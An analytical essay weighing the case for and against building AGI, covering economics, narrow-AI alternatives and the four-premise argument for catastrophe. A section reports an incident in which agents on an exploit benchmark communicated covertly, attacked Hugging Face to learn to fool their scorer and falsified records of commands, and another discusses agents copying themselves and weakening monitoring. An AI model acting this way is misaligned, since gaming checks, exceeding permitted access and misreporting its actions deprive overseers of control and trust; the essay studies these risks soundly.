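AI tools seem to spread fairly quickly. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and ran it on more than 30 million commits by 170,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, whose lead over other countries was modest and shrinking. But they warned that uneven uptake could widen gaps in skill and income.

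Using AI is also different from owning a share of what it earns. Most adults now get their share of the economy's output as wages. Amodei expects people to go on earning for a while by doing whatever AI does badly, but thinks AI will eventually become so capable and cheap that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". He suggests that a universal basic income might be a small part of the answer and admits that nobody has worked out the rest. The economic argument therefore depends on governments agreeing to share wealth they might not control.

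### Protection against other dangers

An essay in Persuasion, written in reply to a call for a treaty banning superintelligence, argues that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it. It suggests that advanced AI could help with pandemics, asteroid strikes, runaway climate change and the collapse of food supplies. Someone might use AI to design a deadly virus, but the same AI might design a vaccine against every such virus, and a ban would block both. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adds that an aligned superintelligence could help countries avoid war.

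This argument works only if AGI would remove more danger than it creates, so the size of the other dangers matters. The natural ones are probably small. Humans have existed for around 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction were 1 in 1,000 per century, they would have had only about a 5% chance of lasting this long (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the true risk is probably lower. People can also work on the threat from asteroids without AGI. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit.

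Humanity's long record of survival is no reassurance about engineered viruses or other recent inventions. Bostrom expects the risks from such inventions to grow as new technologies appear, so the case for AGI as protection rests mainly on these risks. Unfortunately, defence against a virus faces the bottlenecks that slow medicine, while an attack largely avoids them. Factories have to make a vaccine and health workers have to get it to billions of people, whereas a virus spreads by itself. AGI might still favour the defence if it could spot outbreaks early or prepare vaccines in advance, but being able to design both a virus and a vaccine doesn't mean the vaccine would arrive in time.

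### The long-run future

Some supporters of AGI argue from longtermism, the view that people who will live far in the future matter morally, that there could be an enormous number of them, and that people today can affect how their lives go. These supporters claim that a flourishing and technologically mature civilisation, one that had mastered biology and could settle other planets, would need science and coordination beyond unaided human ability. They conclude that without advanced AI, humanity might survive for ages and still achieve only a tiny fraction of what it could have, and that this would be a loss on the scale of extinction.

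This argument assumes that we need AGI to reach a mature civilisation, but supporters rarely defend that assumption in detail. Human science is still advancing. When Amodei says that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biology into five to ten, he implies that human biologists would make the same progress without it within a century. If the same is true of other sciences, AGI would bring the mature civilisation forward by decades or perhaps centuries. That matters a great deal to people alive now, but makes very little difference to a civilisation that might last millions of years.

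Supporters may answer that human minds alone will never solve some problems, such as governing societies on different planets. That may be true, but it would be a reason to build AGI at some point, and a generation that held back would leave the choice open to the next one, whereas extinction would not. Bostrom himself points out that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can, in theory, be best for all present and future people together if they make an existential catastrophe less likely.

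### Does delay cost lives?

People already alive have more to lose from waiting. Bostrom argues that superintelligence could prevent most of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year by curing disease and reversing ageing. Campaigners against superintelligence warn that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", and he compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

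Slow trials and slow distribution weaken this argument less than one might expect. If new treatments took ten years to reach everyone, building AGI a year later would push the whole process back by a year, and about one year's worth of preventable deaths would still occur, only later. If AGI could eventually prevent half of all deaths, each year of delay would lead to about 30 million additional deaths.

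But the calculation holds only if the delay achieves nothing. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of killing everyone means 82 million expected deaths. Even if AGI could prevent every death, a year's delay that lowered the chance of extinction by about three-quarters of a percentage point would save as many lives as it lost. Bostrom doesn't recommend racing ahead regardless, either. In many versions of his model, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before putting it to full use.

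## Is general intelligence the right target, or would narrower AI do?

Supporters of AGI mostly want it as a means to other goals, such as curing cancer or ending poverty. A society could pursue those goals directly and build whatever AI helps most, general or not. Some critics add that AGI is a poor target anyway, because nobody has defined it clearly enough.

### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, sixteen researchers from universities, companies and non-profits, make this criticism in the most detail. They describe six "traps" that stop AI researchers from choosing good goals. They argue that talk of AGI makes each trap worse, though AI research would face all six without it.

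People fall into the "illusion of consensus" when they use the same word and assume they want the same thing. Salvaggio, one of the sixteen, gives the example of a conversation between the columnist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. They first defined AGI as something that could do basically anything a person can do behind a computer, only better. After several revisions they settled on systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs, a definition that Salvaggio notes could describe a calculator. Disagreement can be useful if people notice it. Researchers who study fairness in algorithms, for example, know that "fairness" has several incompatible mathematical definitions, so they have to say which one they mean.

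Pursuing a goal so vague that almost any result looks like progress leads to "supercharging bad science". One team said a model that could link objects to their wider visual context had "imagination", without asking whether this had much to do with human imagination. Salvaggio compares such claims to a theory that bridges understand gravity. A bridge can be well engineered and bear weight without confirming that theory.

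The third trap, "presuming value-neutrality", is treating a choice about values as a technical one. An example is "universal intelligence", a proposed measure of how well a system achieves goals across every environment a computer could simulate. Like health, intelligence is partly a judgement about which abilities are worth having, and that judgement remains even if a formula makes it harder to see.

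In a "goal lottery", luck or incentives decide which goals a field pursues. Researchers chase top scores on popular tests because high scores bring money and prestige, even when those scores are a poor guide to how a system performs in practice. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, lost out in this way for decades while industry invested heavily in "expert systems" built from hand-written rules.

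Developers take on "generality debt" when they count on a tool's future flexibility and put off deciding what the tool is for. The term comes from technical debt, the shortcuts in a program that somebody has to fix later. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, but a system that is supposed to work in any environment has none. Salvaggio sees the same debt in people who accept rising energy use now because they hope AGI will solve climate change later.

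The last trap, "normalized exclusion", is leaving most people and most academic disciplines out of the choice of goals. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed between themselves to count AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. Labour unions have had little say, although nearly every version of the goal involves transforming work.

Some of these traps count against AGI more than others. Incentives and exclusion distort most expensive research, including drug research. The complaint about bad science is weaker than it was, because a computer can check a proof line by line however people define intelligence. Generality debt is the most damaging of the six because it follows from the goal itself. People who want a system for everything can always put off asking what it would be useful for.

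### Does a goal have to be precise?

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that AI researchers set specific goals, pursue many different ones, and include more people in choosing them. A team with a specific goal might try to help radiologists miss fewer tumours, then measure its progress by counting missed tumours. To support many goals, funders would spread computing power across many projects instead of putting most of it into AGI. Users, experts from other fields, people who label training data, and people affected by the results would help choose the goals.

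Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give three reasons for dropping AGI as a goal, even if it can be defined better. They accept that Google DeepMind's attempt at a better definition, which uses levels of performance and breadth, reduces some of the problems, and they can't rule out that someone will produce a version of AGI that avoids the traps. Their first reason is that people like AGI largely because it offers one grand vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many specific goals. The second is that people attach so many hopes and fears to the words "intelligence" and "general" that careful definitions won't stop them from projecting utopias and dystopias onto the terms. The third is that a technical goal makes it easy to forget the people that technology is for. If the field must have a single goal, they suggest that it should be to support and benefit human beings.

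That last suggestion is at least as vague as AGI, but researchers already have ways to check whether a product helps patients or students, and a project that helped nobody would be a clear failure.

Vague goals also have a better record in science than this criticism implies. The researchers who proposed the first workshop on "artificial intelligence" in 1955 had no agreed definition of intelligence, yet they founded a productive field. The "war on cancer" that the United States began in 1971 did not defeat cancer, which turned out to be hundreds of diseases, but it helped pay for the basic biology behind many modern treatments. Those who kept working on neural networks through the decades when the field had little support had no precise specification either, and a rule that allowed only measurable goals might have stopped them.

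Salvaggio answers that the world already has plenty of ambitious problems to inspire scientists. It does, but understanding intelligence is a respectable scientific ambition too, and pursuing it may lead to discoveries that nobody would have made while working on something else. The example of the neural network researchers supports pluralism, since a few of them could follow an unpopular idea while most of the field did other things. A vague goal is more troublesome when it directs most of an industry's money or a government's policy. Investors and voters then need to know whether the project is succeeding and when to stop it, which they can't judge when the builders are able to redefine success.

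The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, makes the political version of this point. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that is supposed to solve everything can take priority over any particular solution. Its main example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed worries about AI's effect on the climate. He argued that people aren't organised to solve climate change anyway, so it is better to build the data centres and let AGI work on the problem. AI Now objects that this leaves out political will, international cooperation and help for people who have lost their homes. In the past, people who promised a technical fix at least had to explain how it would work.

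AI Now also worries that AGI gives technologists authority in fields they don't know well. In one case, researchers reported that an automated laboratory run by AI had discovered more than forty new materials, but two materials chemists soon pointed out systematic errors in the work.

Some of AI Now's arguments are less persuasive than others. It endorses the view that AI can only remix what people have already created, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematical results of 2026. It also complains that warnings about extinction help the industry by making its products sound powerful, which may well be true but has no bearing on whether the warnings are true. It cites the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s, as a failed attempt at general progress in AI. But that programme also had quite specific targets, including a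 self-driving army vehicle, so vagueness can't have been its only problem.

### What AI researchers prefer

Critics of AGI often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main scientific societies. Asked which should come first, 77% of respondents chose designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and 23% chose "the direct pursuit of AGI" (quoted in O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*).

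AAAI (2025) surveyed 475 people. About 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. Just over half were in North America. People could choose which of the survey's many topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other AI with a body. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the 77% is based on roughly 150 to 260 people, most of them outside the companies trying to build AGI.

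The survey's wording is a bigger problem than its sample. Hardly anyone wants AI with an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit, and a researcher could sensibly want both an acceptable balance and AGI. The survey shows that most respondents would put the balance first if they had to choose, but not that they oppose AGI or prefer narrow systems.

There is also little sign that researchers are hostile to AI in general. O'Donovan and colleagues ran a far larger survey in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses, though fewer than one in ten of the people they invited took part. Of those who did, 87% thought that the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks. When asked for their greatest worry, about 10% named misuse, 5% named hype and 3% named existential risk. Both surveys predate the most capable current systems, so opinions may have changed.

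### Five alternatives

The simplest alternative is to build more systems like AlphaFold, which learned to predict protein shapes by training on a large public collection of structures that scientists had worked out by experiment over several decades. A biologist can use a prediction to see where a drug might attach, and can test it in the laboratory. Systems of this kind could preserve much of the benefit to science wherever there is a well-defined question, plenty of good data and a way to check the answer. But many important questions don't meet those conditions. For example, a model couldn't learn to cure dementia by studying successful cures, because there aren't any.

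In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that, instead of a single AGI, companies could provide AI as a large set of services, each with a limited task and limited resources. One service might design circuits, another might translate documents, and others would develop and test new services. A customer could get almost any intellectual work done by combining them. In principle this would provide nearly all the economic and scientific benefits of AGI without any single system needing broad goals of its own or plans that extend beyond its task. Its safety depends on whether the services stay within their limits when people connect them.

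Belova and colleagues give a more detailed design for their societies of specialists, in which each specialist would be a small language model with perhaps 3 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Developers would first write down the structure of a field. In medicine, this might be a knowledge graph, a map of facts such as which drug blocks which protein. They would then use the map to generate training exercises, so that the model practised chains of reasoning that people could check. Belova and colleagues argue that current models reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and coding, where such structures already exist, and that small models could run on phones and use far less energy. Their proposal would still provide expert advice in any field whose structure people can write down. It would do less for fields that depend on tacit judgement, and even in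 medicine somebody has to build the map and keep it up to date.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would restrict an AI's agency, its pursuit of goals through action, but not its breadth. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model generates theories to explain what has been observed, and a second part answers questions by estimating how probable each answer is, given those theories. Developers would train the system to explain what people say and do, whereas current models learn to imitate or please them. Its answers could still influence events by accident, as when an election forecast changes the result. To guard against this, users could ask what would happen in a world where the Scientist AI did not exist.

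Bengio and colleagues see three uses for Scientist AI. It could suggest hypotheses and experiments to human scientists, help researchers build superintelligence more safely, and act as a guardrail on AI agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the chance that a proposed action would do harm and block the action if that chance was too high. This third use needs very strict limits. Suppose a guardrail allows any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm. If agents take a million actions a day, each just under the limit, they will cause nearly one serious harm a day on average.

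The Scientist AI would keep most of the scientific benefits but leave acting to people or other machines. It is still largely a research plan. A user could also turn it into something like an agent by repeatedly asking which action would be most likely to achieve a goal and having a simple program carry out the answer. Bengio and colleagues describe safeguards against hidden goals in the system, but those wouldn't stop a user from doing this.

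Anthony Aguirre, who wants governments to bring about a pause, thinks developers should not build systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. They could still build systems with any one or two of these properties. A self-driving car is autonomous but only drives, and AlphaFold is superhuman at a single task. A chatbot may be general and intelligent but do nothing until someone asks it a question. Aguirre would have governments enforce this restriction by capping the computing power companies may use and making them strictly liable for harm from systems with all three properties. His proposal would allow powerful research assistants and reliable single-purpose machines but rule out the all-purpose artificial worker that needs no supervision, which accounts for much of the economic case for AGI.

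Aguirre's line would be hard to maintain, because a developer can take a general and intelligent model and make it more autonomous by adding tools, a memory and permission to keep working. Regulators would therefore have to watch how people use models as well as how developers train them.

### Would general systems win anyway?

Suppose, for illustration, that a specialist model costs $10 million to train and 1 cent per question to run, while a general model costs $1 billion to train and 10 cents per question to run. Training specialists for 200 fields would cost $2 billion, or $1 billion more than the general model. The specialists would save 9 cents per question, so they would become cheaper overall after about 11 billion questions. With only 50 fields to cover, they would be cheaper from the start.

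So specialists have the advantage in fields with many users. General models do better in fields with few users, such as the law of a small country, because nobody would recover the cost of building a specialist. A real general model can also narrow the gap by using only part of its network for each question. But Belova and colleagues point out that an organisation could update one specialist without retraining all the others.

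Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that specialised systems will also perform better. One of their arguments uses the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. With fixed resources, they say, a system that concentrates on a few tasks should outperform one that tries to do many. They compare this to evolution, which tends to favour animals well adapted to their surroundings over animals that are moderately good everywhere. On this view even humans are specialists, because the best humans do poorly at some tasks compared with machines. An ordinary computer, for example, can easily beat Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best chess player in history.

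The theorem supports less than this. It averages over every possible problem, most of which have no pattern, whereas the problems people care about have a lot in common. A model that learns statistics for medicine can use the same statistics in economics, so breadth can improve performance as well as reduce it. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have raised a different objection, that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited time or memory. That is true, but an AI only as general as a human would still satisfy most definitions of AGI.

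Their own goal isn't very narrow either. They want AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do, and that can also do what humans can't. This is close to ARC Prize's definition of AGI, but with a higher standard of performance, so they seem to object more to the term "AGI" than to the goal it describes.

Another objection is that firms using agents will outcompete firms using tools, because a person has to read a tool's answer and decide what to do, while an agent can act without waiting. The size of this advantage depends on the work. If a laboratory experiment takes two weeks and a scientist needs an hour to approve the next one, waiting for approval adds only 0.3% to each round, but the same wait makes each round 61 times as long for a programming agent that can write and test a change in one minute. Restrictions on agency would therefore cause little delay in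 much of medicine but a great deal in software, where companies already have strong reasons to remove the human. Demirer and colleagues found the largest increase in coding activity from autonomous agents, although far less of it reached users.

Perhaps the most awkward objection to the alternatives is that enough specialist AIs, linked together, would amount to AGI. Belova and colleagues expect their society of specialists to come close to AGI's breadth, and count this in its favour. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) describes how AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of this kind. No single AI agent in it would be general, but together they might be, much as a company can build an aircraft that none of its employees could build alone. The agents might work as a firm or trade in a market.

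Such a patchwork could meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, but it would not meet ARC Prize's if it could use only the skills its specialists already had. However, Drexler's model includes services that create new services. A patchwork that could quickly make a new specialist for any unfamiliar task would meet ARC Prize's definition too.

Dividing the work among agents doesn't make it safe either, because each agent may pursue a reasonable aim while the group does something nobody wanted. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that "a collective of safe agents is not a safe collective by default". It describes agents that harmed other agents or destroyed resources to get materials faster, instead of following a shared strategy.

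A patchwork of narrow systems may still be easier to control than a single general one. People can read the messages that pass between the specialists, disconnect a specialist, or require approval before the group does anything irreversible. They would lose these advantages if they let the specialists exchange messages in a form people can't read, or let the group set its own tasks. A society that wants to avoid the dangers of AGI would therefore have to limit what the connected system may do on its own, as well as keep each part narrow.

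### A cancer drug with and without AGI

A programme to develop a drug for one type of cancer could use specialised AI systems, with human scientists to connect them, or it could hand the whole project to an AGI.

| Stage | What narrower AI could do | What AGI would add |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Search genetic data for proteins that the tumour needs | Notice a useful idea in a field that nobody thought to search |
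| Designing the drug | Predict the protein's shape and rank molecules that might attach to it | Probably little |
| Laboratory and animal tests | Predict toxicity and suggest the next experiment | Work out why a result was unexpected and change the plan unaided |
| Clinical trials | Help to find suitable patients and read their scans | Run the administration, though patients would respond no faster |
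| Approval and manufacture | Check documents and adjust the production process | Coordinate regulators, suppliers and factories without a human manager |

Most of the additions involve connecting the stages or dealing with surprises. People do this work now, so AGI's advantage for a single drug depends on how long they would take. The drug in the earlier example needs six years of thinking and four of physical work. AGI would cut the total to about 4.1 years by thinking 100 times faster. If specialised tools made all the thinking 10 times faster, the drug would take 4.6 years, about six months more than with AGI.

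But narrow tools may not speed up all of the thinking. If they speed up only half of it, the other three years remain and the drug takes 7.3 years. AGI would then save more than three years. The value of generality in medicine depends mainly on how much of the work narrow tools don't cover. A well-organised team with a broad question-answering system like the Scientist AI might have less of this work left than a team with only AlphaFold.

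AGI would also allow many more research programmes to run at once, which matters most where human experts are scarce. A common cancer already has thousands of researchers who can carry a result from one tool to the next. A cancer that affects a few hundred people a year may have only a handful, so a narrow system could design a promising molecule that nobody has time to test.

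## How strong is the argument that AGI would end in catastrophe?

An AGI would speed up the search for a cancer drug only if it kept working on the drug. Many researchers fear that a sufficiently capable system would pursue aims of its own and that people would be unable to stop it. Their argument has four premises:

1. People can build AI systems far more capable than humans.
2. Present methods don't reliably determine what such systems aim at.
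3. Most aims would give a system reasons to gain resources and resist correction.
4. Systems that capable could prevail over the people who tried to stop them.

If all four are true, building such systems with present methods would probably end in human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

The argument is about superintelligence, so it applies to AGI mainly through the risk of an intelligence explosion. For this reason, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping development before AI can automate AI research.

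### "Everyone dies" or "at least 10%"

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and president, Nate Soares, defend the strong version of the argument. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" would kill everyone, perhaps to stop people from building a rival or as a side effect of pursuing something else. Soares was slightly more cautious in a September 2026 essay for Zeteo, where he called this "the most likely outcome".

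The weaker version is that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of extinction, which is reason enough not to rush. Soares says this view has become mainstream among AI researchers. This version clearly rests on weaker premises, though how much risk the benefits could justify is a separate question.

The psychologist Steven Pinker complained in 2023 that people who fear AI reason by adding "one dubious assumption after another", and Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him with approval. Pinker is right that long chains of reasoning are fragile, because the chance that all four premises hold is the product of their probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. If each is 90% likely, the product is 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%. At 80% each it is 41%, and at 50% it is 6%.

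But a combined probability of 10% requires a probability of only about 56% for each premise. So someone who seriously doubts every premise could reject the strong version and still have to accept the weaker one.

### Is there such a thing as "more intelligent"?

Pinker objects mainly to the first premise. In an open letter in September 2026, he argued that stories of AI doom treat intelligence as a single quantity of power, running from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

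The letter was addressed to Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, who replied with an open letter. He argues that GPT-6 is obviously more intelligent than GPT-3, and that the argument only requires this trend to continue past the human level. He adds that AI abilities tend to rise together, so the models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics. In one study he cites, a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' benchmark scores. He also recalls a joke paper from 2017, which argued that machines could never be larger than humans because size has several dimensions, even though a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

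Alexander has the stronger case in this exchange. Pinker doubted in 2022 that larger models would overcome the simple errors of GPT-3, but they did. Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated language models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家* ("Harvard psychologist", 2026).

Pinker's point about experiment still holds, though. A superintelligence would still have to wait for cells to grow, and it might have to learn by trial and error how a government would react to it. The single factor shows that many abilities have improved together so far, but it doesn't show that the skills needed to overpower humanity would improve at the same rate.

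Persuasion also objects that runaway self-improvement is impossible because nearly every process eventually levels off. AI progress probably will too, but the first premise doesn't require unlimited improvement. Alexander points out that nobody has given a good reason to expect progress to level off just below human ability.

### Can developers choose what an AI aims at?

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can say with certainty how a model would act in unfamiliar situations, because developers train models instead of programming goals into them. They point out that current models sometimes lie to users or find unintended ways to score well, despite their developers' efforts to prevent this.

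An obvious reply is that current models mostly do what people ask, and that companies correct many of the failures. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) also complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument or text for its critics to answer. They published the essay through their own company, Mechanize, so they have an interest in the matter.

Their charge has some force. Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only when AI is so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure. If that is true, good behaviour by weaker systems is little evidence that stronger ones will be safe, and critics can hardly produce evidence against the theory in time. However, people can now check one prediction of the second premise, that AI agents will sometimes ignore clear instructions in order to achieve what training has rewarded.

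### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and told each one to use only the specified flaw. But in an estimated 30–40% of the target programs, it was impossible to succeed using that flaw.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined what followed. About 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but expected an automated scorer to read their records and fail them for cheating. OpenAI was running no such check, so they could have handed the answers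 in.

About 700 of the agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. According to a comment on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, at least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious.

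Some agents also falsified records of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans", since their usual target was the scorer.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, though OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the test.

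The investigation had limits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential material from the report. The investigators spent six days on site and had far too many records to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse them. These agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them.

Even so, the incident is strong evidence for the second premise, because hundreds of agents worked for days to get around clear instructions.

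This is weaker evidence about far stronger systems. The agents were trying to get a passing score and showed no sign of trying to rule or harm people. Impossible tasks gave them an unusual incentive to cheat, and one OpenAI researcher said that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A stronger model might have better aims, or similar aims that it hides better.

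One of the investigators was much more alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) gave her personal view that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months earlier. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring, until the company and eventually governments depended on systems the agents controlled.

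A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the third premise is that ordinary aims can lead to such behaviour. But Cotra's 50% is not based on a measured scale. A takeover would require agents to hide a plan from people who were looking for one, and the agents in July hardly tried to do that.

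### Would an AI want power?

Pinker thinks the doom scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. In 2022 he mocked the idea that a tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* replied that he had missed instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. An AI whose only goal was to prove theorems could prove more of them with more computers, and none if someone switched it off, so it would have reason to seek computers and avoid being switched off even without a desire to dominate.

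The July incident offers some support for this. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasons 100 agents gave for joining the attack. It found that 66 of the agents were interested in gaining shared infrastructure or login credentials, which are useful for almost any purpose. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully.

A better objection than Pinker's is that developers don't pick aims at random, so what most aims would lead to matters little. A system whose aim is to answer one question and stop has little use for power. Some of the July agents agreed to end their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer, which doesn't look like self-preservation.

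However, those agents were serving a shared aim that would outlast them. Companies also have good commercial reasons to build agents that persist at long tasks and work around obstacles, and OpenAI itself called the research model a "highly-persistent internal model". So the third premise is fairly plausible for the agents that companies most want to sell, and much less plausible for systems that only answer questions.

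### Could it win?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best case against the fourth premise in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world roughly as electricity did, over decades and under human control. They argue that even a very capable system has little power until people connect it to hospitals, factories or weapons, and that people are slow to do so where mistakes are dangerous. An unreliable system's faults would usually show up in less important jobs first. Even if nobody has solved alignment, companies can also limit each system's access, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs.

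All of this depends on people keeping the controls in place. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told a US Senate hearing in September that agents do too much work, too fast, for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI to monitor AI. At the same hearing, Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, predicted that AI companies that automate their research will have swarms of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face. Humans would then be like a board of directors that relies on AI-generated explanations of what the company is doing.

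The July incident supports both sides. OpenAI failed to isolate its agents, and it says they went on to compromise more of its own systems after 13 July. But Hugging Face had locked them out by that date, and the agents never achieved their aim of reliably fooling the scorer. Many had stopped running on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish.

Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) offers a broader reason for doubt. People have predicted that nuclear war, overpopulation and pollution would each destroy civilisation, and none has. It accepts that people should judge each prediction on its own reasoning. The record can also only include failed predictions of extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

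The fourth premise is the least certain. It might be false if people hand over control slowly and keep the ability to take it back, which nothing so far rules out. The evidence therefore does not fully support the strong version of the argument. The weaker version requires only a realistic chance that competing companies will hand over control too fast, and several are already trying to automate their own research.

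### Misuse

AI could also contribute to a catastrophe by doing exactly what someone asks. A group that wanted to start a pandemic might use it to design a virus and plan how to make and release it. This risk doesn't depend on the last three premises. Solving alignment wouldn't prevent it either, because a perfectly obedient system would obey the group too. Even Pinker takes bioterrorism and AI-assisted cyberattacks seriously.

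There is some evidence that current safeguards are weak. The US Government Accountability Office tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and within 12 hours each had produced information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). OpenAI replied that the test used an older version of ChatGPT and that its newer models are safer. Even with a plan, a group that wanted to cause a pandemic would still need materials, a laboratory and practical skill.

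Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive misuse, even if the damage was unprecedented. Isolated communities might escape a virus, whereas a hostile superintelligence could keep looking for survivors. Disasters caused by misuse may well be more likely than those caused by a hostile superintelligence, but a smaller share of them would be existential catastrophes.

### The published probabilities

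Many people have estimated the probability of catastrophe. Scher and colleagues collected several estimates, and others appear in Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* and Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*.

| Who and when | What the estimate covers | Estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | An "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms humans at all tasks | 38% of respondents said at least 10% | Scher and colleagues |
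| Same survey | Extinction or something similarly bad | Median 5–10%, mean 15–20% | Noahpinion |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | "it turns out catastrophic" | 20% | Scher and colleagues |
| Dario Amodei, 2023 | Something goes "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | 10–25% | Scher and colleagues |
| Scott Alexander, June 2026 | AI causes human extinction | 20% | IT之家 |
| Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, September 2026 | AI wipes out humanity within ten years | Over 10% | Prospect |

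Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" on the BBC on 9 September. Sam Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", but gave no number.

These estimates measure different things, so averaging them would make little sense. A catastrophe for civilisation might not kill everyone. Some estimates also assume that the AI exists, while others include the chance that nobody builds it. For example, if superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and a 20% chance of causing extinction soon afterwards if it does, the overall chance of extinction from it in that decade is only 10%. In the survey, the mean is well above the median because a minority of researchers gave very high figures.

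The numbers are also judgements. We can check a weather forecaster's 20% chance of rain by seeing whether it rains on about a fifth of such days, but we have no record of past superintelligences to check these estimates against, and we can't repeat the experiment. Prospect criticises the press for assuming that the people who make a technology know best. Hubinger may learn a lot from his work about how models behave in training, but he learns much less from it about how governments would respond to a dangerous one, and his estimate depends on both.

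## Would AGI be worth having even if it stayed under control?

If researchers solved alignment and every AGI reliably did what its owner intended, people would no longer have to fear that the machines would turn on them. But they would still have to live with what the owners chose to do with AGI, and with the consequences of nobody needing their work. Fairer ownership might answer some objections to controlled AGI, but others would remain even if everyone had an equal share.

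### Rulers who need nobody

Even a dictator needs other people. Workers produce the wealth he taxes, officials collect the taxes and soldiers protect him, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. An obedient AGI with enough robots could do all of these jobs without ever refusing.

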